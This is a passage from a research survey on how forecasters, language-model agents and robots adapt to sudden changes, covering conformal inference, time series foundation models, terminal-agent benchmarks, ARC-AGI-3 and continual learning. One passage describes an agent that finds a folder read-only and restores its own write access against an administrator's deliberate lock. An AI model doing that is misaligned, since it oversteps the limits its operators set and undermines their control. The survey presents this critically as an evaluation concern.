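Persistent forecast errors can also mislead researchers about the economy. Tabor argues in *Fixed Models in a Changing World* that economists often assume the economy's structure is constant and then treat the resulting errors as puzzles about people's behaviour. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, inflation fell less than its usual relation with unemployment implied, and many economists looked for an explanation in new frictions or better-anchored expectations. Tabor accepts that these may play a part, but thinks economists should first check whether the relation had changed.

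Castle and Hendry applied their approach to the pandemic with Jurgen Doornik. From mid-March 2020 they published short-term forecasts of confirmed COVID-19 cases and deaths. *Short-term forecasting of the coronavirus pandemic* (2022) describes the method. They fitted a flexible trend to recent data and extended it, with some constraints, over the next few days. They made no assumptions about how the virus spread or whether lockdowns worked. Early in the pandemic, their method forecast better than some epidemiological models, which calculate how infections pass through a population.

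That supports quick correction from recent data for forecasts a few days ahead. Governments still need epidemiological models for decisions such as whether to close schools, because a trend fitted to past cases can't show what would happen under each choice. Doornik, Castle and Hendry present their forecasts as a complement to epidemiological models.

### Correcting the stated uncertainty

A forecaster can also correct its stated uncertainty. Conformal inference turns any forecast into an interval. For a 90 percent interval, it sets the width to cover 90 percent of past errors. If new errors resemble past ones, the true value falls outside the interval about 10 percent of the time. After an abrupt change, errors may be much larger, which would make the old width too small.

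Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add a simple update:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, and err(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. At time t, the method uses the interval width that covered a share 1 − α(t) of past errors, so a lower α(t) gives a wider interval. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so the changes cancel out when one interval in ten misses.

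The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change. Once α(t) falls below 0, the method makes the interval infinitely wide. It then can't miss, so α(t) rises. In the same way, α(t) can't go far above 1, where the interval is empty and always misses. So α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over T steps gives γ times the total of α − err(t), and this total can't be large because α(t) has nowhere to go. Hence

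|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the limit after 1,000 steps is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the share of misses must be between 8.1 and 11.9 percent, even if a pandemic starts halfway through. Gibbs and Candès used a smaller step size in their own tests, γ = 0.005, because large ones make the width fluctuate. With that step size, the limit after 1,000 steps is 0.181, and it takes more than 9,500 steps to fall to 0.019.

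*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 review of the field, points out that this guarantee is weaker than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The misses may cluster on the days when accuracy matters most. The method may also meet the guarantee with intervals that are useless to a grid operator. Suppose a lasting shock makes every error larger than any on the list of past errors, and nobody updates the list. After three misses in a row, α(t) goes from 0.1 to −0.035, and the interval is infinite for seven days. Then α(t) returns to 0, the interval is finite again, and it misses. From then on, the method gives an infinite interval for nine days out of ten and misses on the tenth, so its miss rate is exactly 10 percent.

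In practice the method did much better than that. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock market volatility, refitting the forecasting model each day to the previous 1,250 trading days. A version with a constant α failed to cover the swings in the stock of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to 90 percent coverage. They show four of twelve stocks, chosen because the constant version clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive version did well on all twelve. When they measured errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the predicted volatility, coverage varied much more. The method also needs the true value soon after each forecast, and it does not improve the forecast at the centre of the interval.

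### Pretrained forecasters and sudden breaks

Since then, researchers have built large forecasting models that they train once on many kinds of data. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that such a model forecasts a new series from that series' history, without re-estimating the model's parameters. The model is therefore a rule with memory and could in principle respond to a lockdown as soon as lockdown demand appeared in its input.

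Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error*, argue that past values alone aren't enough to determine the best forecast. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 might come from a share price with an upward drift or from a machine levelling off at 10, and the best forecast is different for each. (Their equation for the machine wouldn't give exactly these numbers, but noise could hide the difference.) They want researchers to stop ranking time series foundation models mainly by their accuracy without retraining, and to measure how long the models take to recover after an outside intervention. Neither the French study nor the competition includes that measure.

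In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of 30 examples in which the rule linking inputs to outputs changed once. Some networks received the time of the change and others had to infer it. Every version's error jumped at the change. The networks without the exact time recovered more slowly and were less accurate before the change because they had to hedge against it. These networks still came close to the best possible method for what they knew, which weighs every possible time of the change by how well it fits the data.

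Dudley and colleagues then supplied a pretrained forecaster with the timing of real changes. Without retraining, its forecasts improved for both infectious disease and market volatility around US central bank announcements. Marking the break in the French filter had a similar benefit, and in both cases the information came from outside the data series.

A program can try to detect the break itself. In *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare a model's recent errors with its earlier ones and retrain it intensively when the errors have clearly grown. They mix in older data with added noise so that retraining doesn't erase what the model learned earlier. Across six data sets, this reduced the mean squared error of a simple neural network by 44 percent, or by 32 percent when the true values arrived with a realistic delay.

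Updating a network during use has a mixed record after sudden changes. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) added three kinds of artificial shift to a standard data set. Small updates helped when the average or the spread drifted gradually. When the structure switched abruptly, errors stayed large after adaptation, and the forecasts were worse than those of a simple baseline. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) leaves the pretrained model frozen and combines its forecasts with those of a small model that keeps learning. The combination was consistently more accurate on standard benchmarks, which don't isolate sudden shocks.

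Frozen pretrained models do well on some data from unsettled periods. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that its model's one-week-ahead forecasts of respiratory disease were competitive with an operational combination of forecasts. The model also forecast the components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025, years which include the 2022 inflation surge. It only matched ordinary statistical methods when it forecast each component alone, but did significantly better when it could use the other components as context.

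The results are less reassuring for electricity demand. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026), Chronos-2 was the most accurate model overall, but a network trained specifically for the task was more robust when inputs such as the weather forecast were very uncertain. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that Chronos-2 and another pretrained model forecast demand well in general but were less accurate on several days close to public holidays. Since these models make errors around holidays, which recur every year and are known in advance, there is little reason to expect accurate forecasts on the first day of a lockdown.

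## Whether broader training removes the need to adapt

The pretrained forecasters trained mainly on series of numbers, while large language models train on a much wider range of material. This suggests another way to handle surprises, by training on more of the world. Each addition to the training data makes some out-of-distribution event ordinary, so a system with broad enough training might hardly ever need to adapt. Critics answer that the events its training still doesn't cover may matter most.

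Both sides could be right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a million kinds of event are possible, ranked from most to least common, and the kind at rank k makes up 1/(k(k + 1)) of all events. The most common kind then accounts for half of all events, the second for a sixth and the third for a twelfth.

| Kinds of event that training covers | Share of events covered | Harm left if all events are equally harmful | Harm left if harm grows in proportion to rank |
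|---|---|---|---|
| The commonest 99 | 99% | 1% | 69% |
| The commonest 9,999 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 34% |

In the last column, covering a hundred times as many kinds of event only halves the remaining harm. These numbers are invented, and many rare events do little harm. But a test on typical cases measures roughly the second column, and we can't infer from that alone which of the other two applies.

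Broader training could cover the event itself, or it could teach a general procedure for working out unfamiliar situations, which the system then carries out in memory with its weights frozen. Only the first removes the need to adapt, and it is hard to tell from outside which one explains a success. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The training data can't have included that game, but they presumably included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire.

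### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

In 2019 the American defence research agency DARPA started a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Some teams built agents for games such as Monopoly, and others devised changes to the games that they kept secret from the builders. Evaluators could then compare an agent designed to handle novelty with a baseline agent without that ability. The baseline's losses show how much a change hurts performance, and the difference between the two agents shows how much of that harm the design prevents.

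In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) observe that research on novelty has mostly used games and simulations, with agents that contain an explicit model of their world. They instead tested terminal agents, general-purpose language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

Their program, AGNI, starts from a task that the language model GPT-5.5 has completed at least once. It searches the successful run for an assumption missing from the instructions, such as that the agent can write files to a certain folder. Without warning the agent, it then changes the computer so that the assumption is false, perhaps by making the folder read-only. It leaves the instructions and the marking script unchanged. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the original solution now fails, a revised solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once by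 dealing with the change.

Singh and colleagues ran seven models five times each on 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections. The table gives success rates in percent for two of them.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
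| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 39.8 |

On the third collection, the average fell from 63.6 to 37.6 percent. Singh and colleagues stress that a model's success on the original tasks doesn't reliably predict how well it adapts. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but scored 12 points lower on the changed ones. Still, more capable models generally adapted better. The four that did best on the original Endless Terminals tasks all scored above 60 percent on the changed versions, while the other three scored below 36.

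AGNI discards every change that leaves the original solution working, so these figures measure only what happens after a change that breaks it. They don't show how often a change in software makes an agent fail.

GPT-5.5's own results are also harder to interpret, because it supplied the original runs and then generated, implemented and filtered the changes. The filter removes any change that GPT-5.5 never overcame, which probably raises its scores. But the changes target assumptions from its own runs, which could lower them. The second effect seems small, because the tested models encountered the changed component in at least 90.7 percent of runs on each collection, so they must have relied on much the same assumptions.

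The filter matters more for the argument about breadth because a language model proposed and then solved every change in the collection. None of the changes therefore lies far outside what such models can represent, yet average success still fell by 16 to 31 points.

### Agents that notice the change and carry on

Singh and colleagues also ran the changed tasks with instructions that stated exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it. This recovered 72 percent of the lost success on average, with a range of 59 to 82 percent across models. The agents mostly had the skills for the changed tasks but failed to work out that they needed them. Marking the date of the lockdown similarly helped the French forecaster.

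But the models had often detected that something was wrong. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 detected the change about equally often but then behaved differently.

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. They also gave up sooner, adding an average of less than one turn to their usual number, while the stronger models added 1.4 to 2.2. A GPT-5.5 judge assigned the stages, so the table may favour GPT-5.5's way of reasoning, but the gap between the two models in final success is just as wide.

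Some models adapted better when they reasoned more. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate on changed tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 percent without changing its weights. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

An agent can pass these tests by doing something its operator doesn't want. By Singh and colleagues' definition, an agent that finds a folder read-only and restores its own write access has adapted. That is right if the setting was an accident, but if an administrator locked the folder on purpose, the agent should have stopped and asked. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by taking harmful actions or violating constraints, and say that evaluations should look at its behaviour as well as the outcome.

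### Training on broken tasks

Singh and colleagues then tested the effect of broader training directly. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks. They trained other copies on sets of the same size in which half the tasks were AGNI's changed versions. They then tested each trained model on new Endless Terminals tasks.

| Training | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks | Second figure as a share of the first |
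|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of the same ones | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The last set, with the model naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

More ordinary training made the model better at everything but left the last column unchanged. Replacing half of the ordinary tasks with changed ones more than doubled success on changed tasks and had almost no effect on the original ones. In the last row, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding those labels to the instructions of an already trained model also helped, but only by about three points. Rewarding the model for particular patterns of labels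 added less than one point at best, and one such reward lowered success on changed tasks to 25.1 percent.

The training method matters as well as the kinds of task. A different method, called ECHO, reached 26.3 percent on changed tasks after training only on ordinary ones, which is close to the result of training on tasks with broken assumptions.

This is good evidence that broader training can teach a model to cope with changes in tasks it has never seen. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of change, because AGNI produced the changes used in both training and testing. On the TB-Lite collection, whose tasks come from elsewhere, success on changed tasks nearly doubled but remained low, rising from 2.7 to 5.0 percent.

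### Robots that reach for an object that has gone

Robotics is a harder test of whether training on some changes prepares a system for others. Many robot policies now score above 90 percent on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that some of these policies reach for a tin of soup even when it has been removed, and make nearly the same movements when the instruction is nonsense.

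The benchmark applies 22 kinds of change before a task begins and 20 during it. These include moving an object, putting an obstacle in the way, disturbing the camera and delaying the robot's actions. The table shows six of the 17 policies tested.

| Policy | Normal conditions | Changed before the task | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
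| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four LIBERO task suites | 92.5% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on the varied LIBERO-Plus data | 92.1% | 59.2% | 63.8% |

Over all 17 policies, changes before the task lowered success by 32 points on average, and changes during it by 26.5 points. The two groups contain different changes, so these averages don't show that mid-task changes are easier to handle. Among similar changes, sometimes the earlier one lowers success more and sometimes the later one does. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7 percent of runs when an object's target location was changed before the run, but in only 29.2 percent when it moved during the run. When the camera was changed, it succeeded in 6.3 percent of runs if the change came before the task and 60.8 percent if it came during the task, perhaps because the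 robot had already done part of the task with the original view.

The last two rows of the table are the most direct evidence on whether broader training helps. Training OpenVLA-OFT on data from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier benchmark with different variations, made no real difference to how it handled the variations tested here. Training on changes that matched those in the test worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, then tested it on other tasks under five families of change.

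| Change | π0.5 before | π0.5 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Robot's own state | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Camera calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Position of the object | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Position of the target | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

More than two-thirds of the average gain comes from the obstacles. With a miscalibrated camera, the policy still failed about four times in five.

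Fresh information wasn't enough either. One experiment compared runs that gave the policy live images with runs that kept showing it the last image from before the change. In normal conditions, live images raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 51 percentage points over frozen ones. After the target object moved, the live images showed its new position, but the policy made little use of it, succeeding 5.4 percent of the time compared with 0.0 percent with frozen images.

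Pausing after the change, a crude intervention, did better. It raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies tested, bringing them close to their normal level, but lowered it by 16 points for the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT. Pausing requires no understanding of what has changed, so it can be used for any kind of surprise, provided that waiting is safe.

Combinations of changes are a problem for the claim that a system that has learned to handle changes separately can handle them together. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0 percent of runs with one change to the task conditions and in 92.5 percent with one change to the scene. If the two caused failures independently, it should succeed in about 65 percent of runs with both, but it succeeded in only 12.5 percent. However, the other four policies tested on this pair also succeeded in between 9 and 13 percent of runs. These rates are all close to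 one in eight, and the benchmark has eight test tasks, so the combination may have made seven of them nearly impossible for any policy. If so, the result is weak evidence about how robustness to separate changes combines.

### Games without instructions

The terminal agents and the robots at least had a familiar task, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must learn by acting what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. The games use no language and require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that each new level in the preview version also added mechanics.

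The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who finished the same level. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

In March 2026, frontier AI systems scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the same Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves.

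ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9 percent on a second harness, called the Provider Adapter. The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI found that this harness discarded its model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

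| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra does better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The Next Web also objects to a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, because those figures come from different harnesses. An EconoTimes article of 28 October 2026 still gives the two September results.

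### Wider coverage or better adaptation

Changing a model's memory while keeping the model the same helps separate the effect of broader training from that of adaptation. Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its history. Broader training can't explain either gain, because the weights didn't change. The models must have been using what they had learned earlier in the game.

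Astra's records fit this explanation. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's rules and objects in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels.

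The second comparison keeps the harness the same and changes the model. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. The scores don't show what OpenAI changed to produce this gain. Astra may be better at learning rules from experience, or its training may have included more games like these. Mazes, guards and patrols are common in video games, so Astra may have recognised some of the rules it appears to have discovered. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation reports leading scores only on tasks it hasn't published, to reduce the risk of overfitting. This makes it harder to memorise the test games, but a developer can still train on the public ones or invent thousands of similar ones.

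Both explanations are probably partly true. A model with no relevant background would have too many possible rules to test, and one that couldn't revise its guesses would fail at the first new mechanic. Very broad training may not be essential, though. ARC Prize reports that the best open entry in its own competition by the end of June used a small language model that treated each game as a programming problem, writing and running code to play it.

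Supporters of broad training can also point to abilities that appear outside the areas a developer trained for. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 percent for the previous version. It beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and Anthropic says its skill extends to robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. If that is right, training can cover more than the tasks it includes. But a high score on new tasks doesn't show what the model would do if the robot's camera slipped halfway through one of them.

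ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle that question either. ARC Prize notes that the games follow fixed, deterministic rules and have closed-ended goals, so one careful observation can establish how a control works. The player also knows from the first move that the game is unfamiliar. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the agent starts with a plan that has worked before and has to discover that one of its assumptions is no longer true. Learning a new game and discovering a false assumption seem to be different abilities. GPT-5.5 overcame about three-quarters or more of the changed terminal tasks on the two collections in the table, but scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Astra has succeeded at learning new games, but it wasn't among the seven models tested, so we don't yet know how readily it gives up an old assumption.

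## What changing the weights gains and what it damages

Astra kept the rules it worked out during a game in its notes and saved reasoning rather than in its weights, so another copy of the model would have to work them out again unless somebody gave it the notes. Some researchers think a system in a changing world must eventually write what it learns into its weights. Others expect memory to be enough, or fear that updates will damage what the model already knows. The open questions are whether corrections have to be written into the weights and, when they are, whether the benefit outweighs the damage.

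### Longer memory or new weights

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has no doubt that changing the weights brings gains. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview, a host pointed out that chatbots store memories about their users and learn in context. "Their weights never change," Sutton replied. He finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from "something that doesn't learn at all anymore". Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the answer because they founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

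The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion from his experience as an employer. In June 2025 he called language models' inability to keep learning a "huge huge problem". Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that the laboratories pay a supply chain of companies to build practice environments where models learn to use Excel or a web browser. If a human-like learner were close, he wrote, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed", presumably because such a learner could pick up Excel at work.

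In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for memory to Patel. He compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A context of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. Amodei thinks that in-context learning and broad training "may just be enough" for most of what he expects from AI, and he called longer contexts "an engineering and inference problem". But he also said that Anthropic was working on models that learn on the job, and that it had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

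Patel objected that his video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. He suspects that AI has advanced quickly in programming because a codebase already records what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since the model reads the codebase and learns in context what might take a person six months. Both could be right, because learning in context works well when somebody has written the relevant knowledge down, and an editor's feel for an audience is mostly unwritten.

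They also disagreed about how long contexts can get. Patel said that context lengths had stayed in roughly the same range since GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens in 2023, and that models use very long ones less well. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts the growth at 30 times a year and says frontier models are getting much better at using the extra length.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

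*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a language model. Most of the tests use Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. The model receives new data in several stages, and after each stage the researchers test it on data from every stage.

| Method | How it learns | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites its instructions and keeps the versions that score best | Prompt |
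| ACE | Adds advice to a written playbook | Prompt |
| SFT | Trains on correct answers | All weights |
| SDFT | Trains on new data while staying close to its own earlier predictions | All weights |
| GRPO | Tries several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average | All weights |
| SDPO | Learns to prefer its better answers to its worse ones | All weights |
| Cartridges | Compresses documents into a small trained memory | Added memory |
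| In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights for each input, then resets them | A few weights, temporarily |

The first kind of change was a new subject. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved financial accuracy by almost 40 percent during the finance stage, then lost nearly all that gain during the biology stage. ACE lost its gain in the same way. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. The two compression methods were steadier than the prompt methods but learned little.

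Forgetting isn't unique to weight updates, since it also occurred with GEPA and ACE, which don't change the weights. A prompt has limited room and influence, and new instructions can crowd out or contradict old ones.

The second kind was a change in facts. The researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and collected facts that had changed and facts that had not. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 24 percent in the last stage, but its score on the stable facts fell from 32 to 26 percent. SDFT's score on the stable facts fell from about 30 to 15 percent. Staying close to its earlier predictions had helped it across subjects but did not prevent this loss. GRPO did best among the methods that update weights. On changed facts it averaged 1.6 percentage points above the untrained model, peaking at 6.2, and it mostly retained the stable ones.

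These differences are small for the size of the test. Each score comes from 50 questions, with eight attempts at each, so 1.6 points is equivalent to less than one question, and SDFT's loss to seven or eight. Many of the "changes" were also just edits to formatting or lists. When the researchers removed those and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer harmed the stable facts, though it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 22 percent on the last set of changed facts, where the untrained model scored 17. So the evidence that self-distillation corrupts stable knowledge is weak, but there is still evidence after these corrections that reinforcement learning helps with changed facts.

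For the third kind, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year at a time from 2015 to 2020. GRPO's accuracy dropped on both past and future years. A share price can rise for reasons unrelated to the report, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning happened to end in "up". ACE fitted past years but couldn't predict later ones. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from around chance to about 62 percent, and Cartridges stayed between 55 and 58 percent throughout. If SDFT's last figure comes from the 50 test reports for 2020, it means 31 correct predictions, and random guessing would do at least as well about 6 percent of the time.

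The fourth kind of change came from the agent's own actions. In a copy of Gmail, for example, it had to create a label, rename it, and then apply the renamed label to a particular email. The researchers tested only two methods, on different models. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Qwen3-8B completed no three-step tasks without training. After training on a larger model's successful runs, it completed 40 percent of them, but only 6.7 percent of ten-step tasks.

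This part of the study also bears on Amodei's argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite can take in a million tokens, about eight times as many as DeepSeek-V3.2. But as the Gmail tasks grew from one step to three, its success rate fell from 47 to 7 percent, while DeepSeek's fell from 70 to 30. This shows that a model that can take in more text won't necessarily use it well, though Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025, so the result isn't evidence about today's best models.

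In the comparison, rewriting the prompt was the quickest way to pick up new facts, but only a weight update retained skills across all three subjects. The researchers warn against treating the results as a ranking, because larger models or models that reason step by step might behave differently. Training was also brief, at about 16 update steps per stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) looked weak partly because the researchers had to slow its learning to stop it collapsing.

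### A robot that retrains when its predictions fail

A model that updates its own weights needs a way to determine when to start and stop. Domberg and Schildbach (2026) let the robot determine both in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. Their method uses DreamerV3, a program that learns a world model (a simulator of the robot's surroundings) and trains its policy mostly inside it.

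While the robot works, the world model predicts the next 15 steps, and the program later compares these predictions with what happened. It tracks the average prediction error for the robot's measurements and the prediction error for the reward. If either moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, retraining begins. The robot keeps operating, collects new data, refits the world model and retrains the policy inside it. The program discards all data from before the change, because the robot's body or the floor may now be different.

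Retraining stops when the reward, both prediction errors and several internal measures have all settled. One of these is the advantage, which measures how much better the policy's chosen actions are than the program estimated. A high advantage means the policy is still improving. Domberg and Schildbach use several measures because any one can be misleading. For example, the policy may stop improving only because the world model hasn't yet learned the harder situations.

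| Robot | Change | Time to recover most of its performance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stick figure | One joint loses half its gearing | Under 10,000 steps, about 2 minutes |
| Simulated four-legged ANYmal | One hind leg limited to a third of its speed | About 5,000 steps, or 4 minutes |
| Real model car | Move from simulation to a real track | About 10,000 steps, or 8 minutes |
| Real model car | Socks on the rear wheels | Up to about 10,000 steps |

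The car needed about 40,000 steps to get back to the rewards it had earned in simulation, which is over half an hour at 20 steps a second. It hit the walls before it recovered. With socks on its wheels, it ended up driving slightly slower. One of the ANYmal runs never settled, and the program eventually stopped it.

The socks also exposed a weakness in the trigger. They caused a clear jump in the error for the car's rate of turn but hardly changed the average error over all measurements. The reward was a better sign, since it fell by about 20 percent. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, ordinary driving would also set off a false alarm every 20 to 40 seconds. Successive errors overlap, so real false alarms would be less frequent, but Domberg and Schildbach don't report a rate.

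The robots with frozen weights described earlier recovered in seconds instead of minutes, but they had practised on thousands of varied bodies. DreamerV3 also carries a memory from step to step, but these robots' training had involved little need to adapt, and the memory did not enable them to recover. The study therefore shows that weight updates can help when training hasn't prepared the memory for adapting, but it doesn't rule out that memory could have been enough with different training.

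Domberg and Schildbach did not try to preserve old skills. They argue that a car that kept practising on data from before the socks were put on might go on taking corners too fast. This makes sense if the change is permanent, but if the socks come off, the car has to learn again. They also concede that a robot learning by reinforcement has to repeat a mistake several times before it stops making it, which rules the method out for many real machines.

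### Growing confident in the wrong class

The robot can measure its reward, but test-time adaptation usually has no feedback. Tent, which Zhou and colleagues tested, instead reduces entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are. Entropy is highest when the model gives every class the same probability and zero when it gives one class a probability of 1.

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs, and fog makes every picture look slightly more like a cat. The model now gives a typical cat picture an 86 percent chance of being a cat and a typical dog picture 45 percent, so it still classifies both correctly. It then adjusts a single number, its overall bias towards "cat", in steps that reduce the average entropy of its predictions over equal numbers of cats and dogs.

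| Updates | Chance of "cat" for a cat | Chance of "cat" for a dog | Model's average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 45% | 70% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 56% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 70% | 82% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% | 91% | 50% |
| 4 | 99% | 92% | 95% | 50% |

Each picture moves the shared number towards the answer the model already rates as more likely. The cats move it a lot, while the dogs, which the model rates as only slightly more likely to be dogs than cats, barely move it the other way. After one update the model labels the dogs as cats, so they also move the number towards "cat". The model ends up labelling every picture a cat, even though the quantity it optimises improves at every step. In the terms of Zhou and colleagues' work on recovery time, the signal no longer points towards lower true error.

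Early results were promising, but later tests found serious limits. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) adjusted only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside it, and achieved the lowest error then reported on ImageNet-C. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that no existing method handled all the common kinds of shift, even with the best settings. *RDumb* (Press and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on much longer streams of images, and all but one eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. A baseline that periodically restored the original weights matched or beat the more elaborate methods.

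Resetting limits how far an error can grow, but it also erases whatever the model has usefully learned.

### A model that learns from its own text

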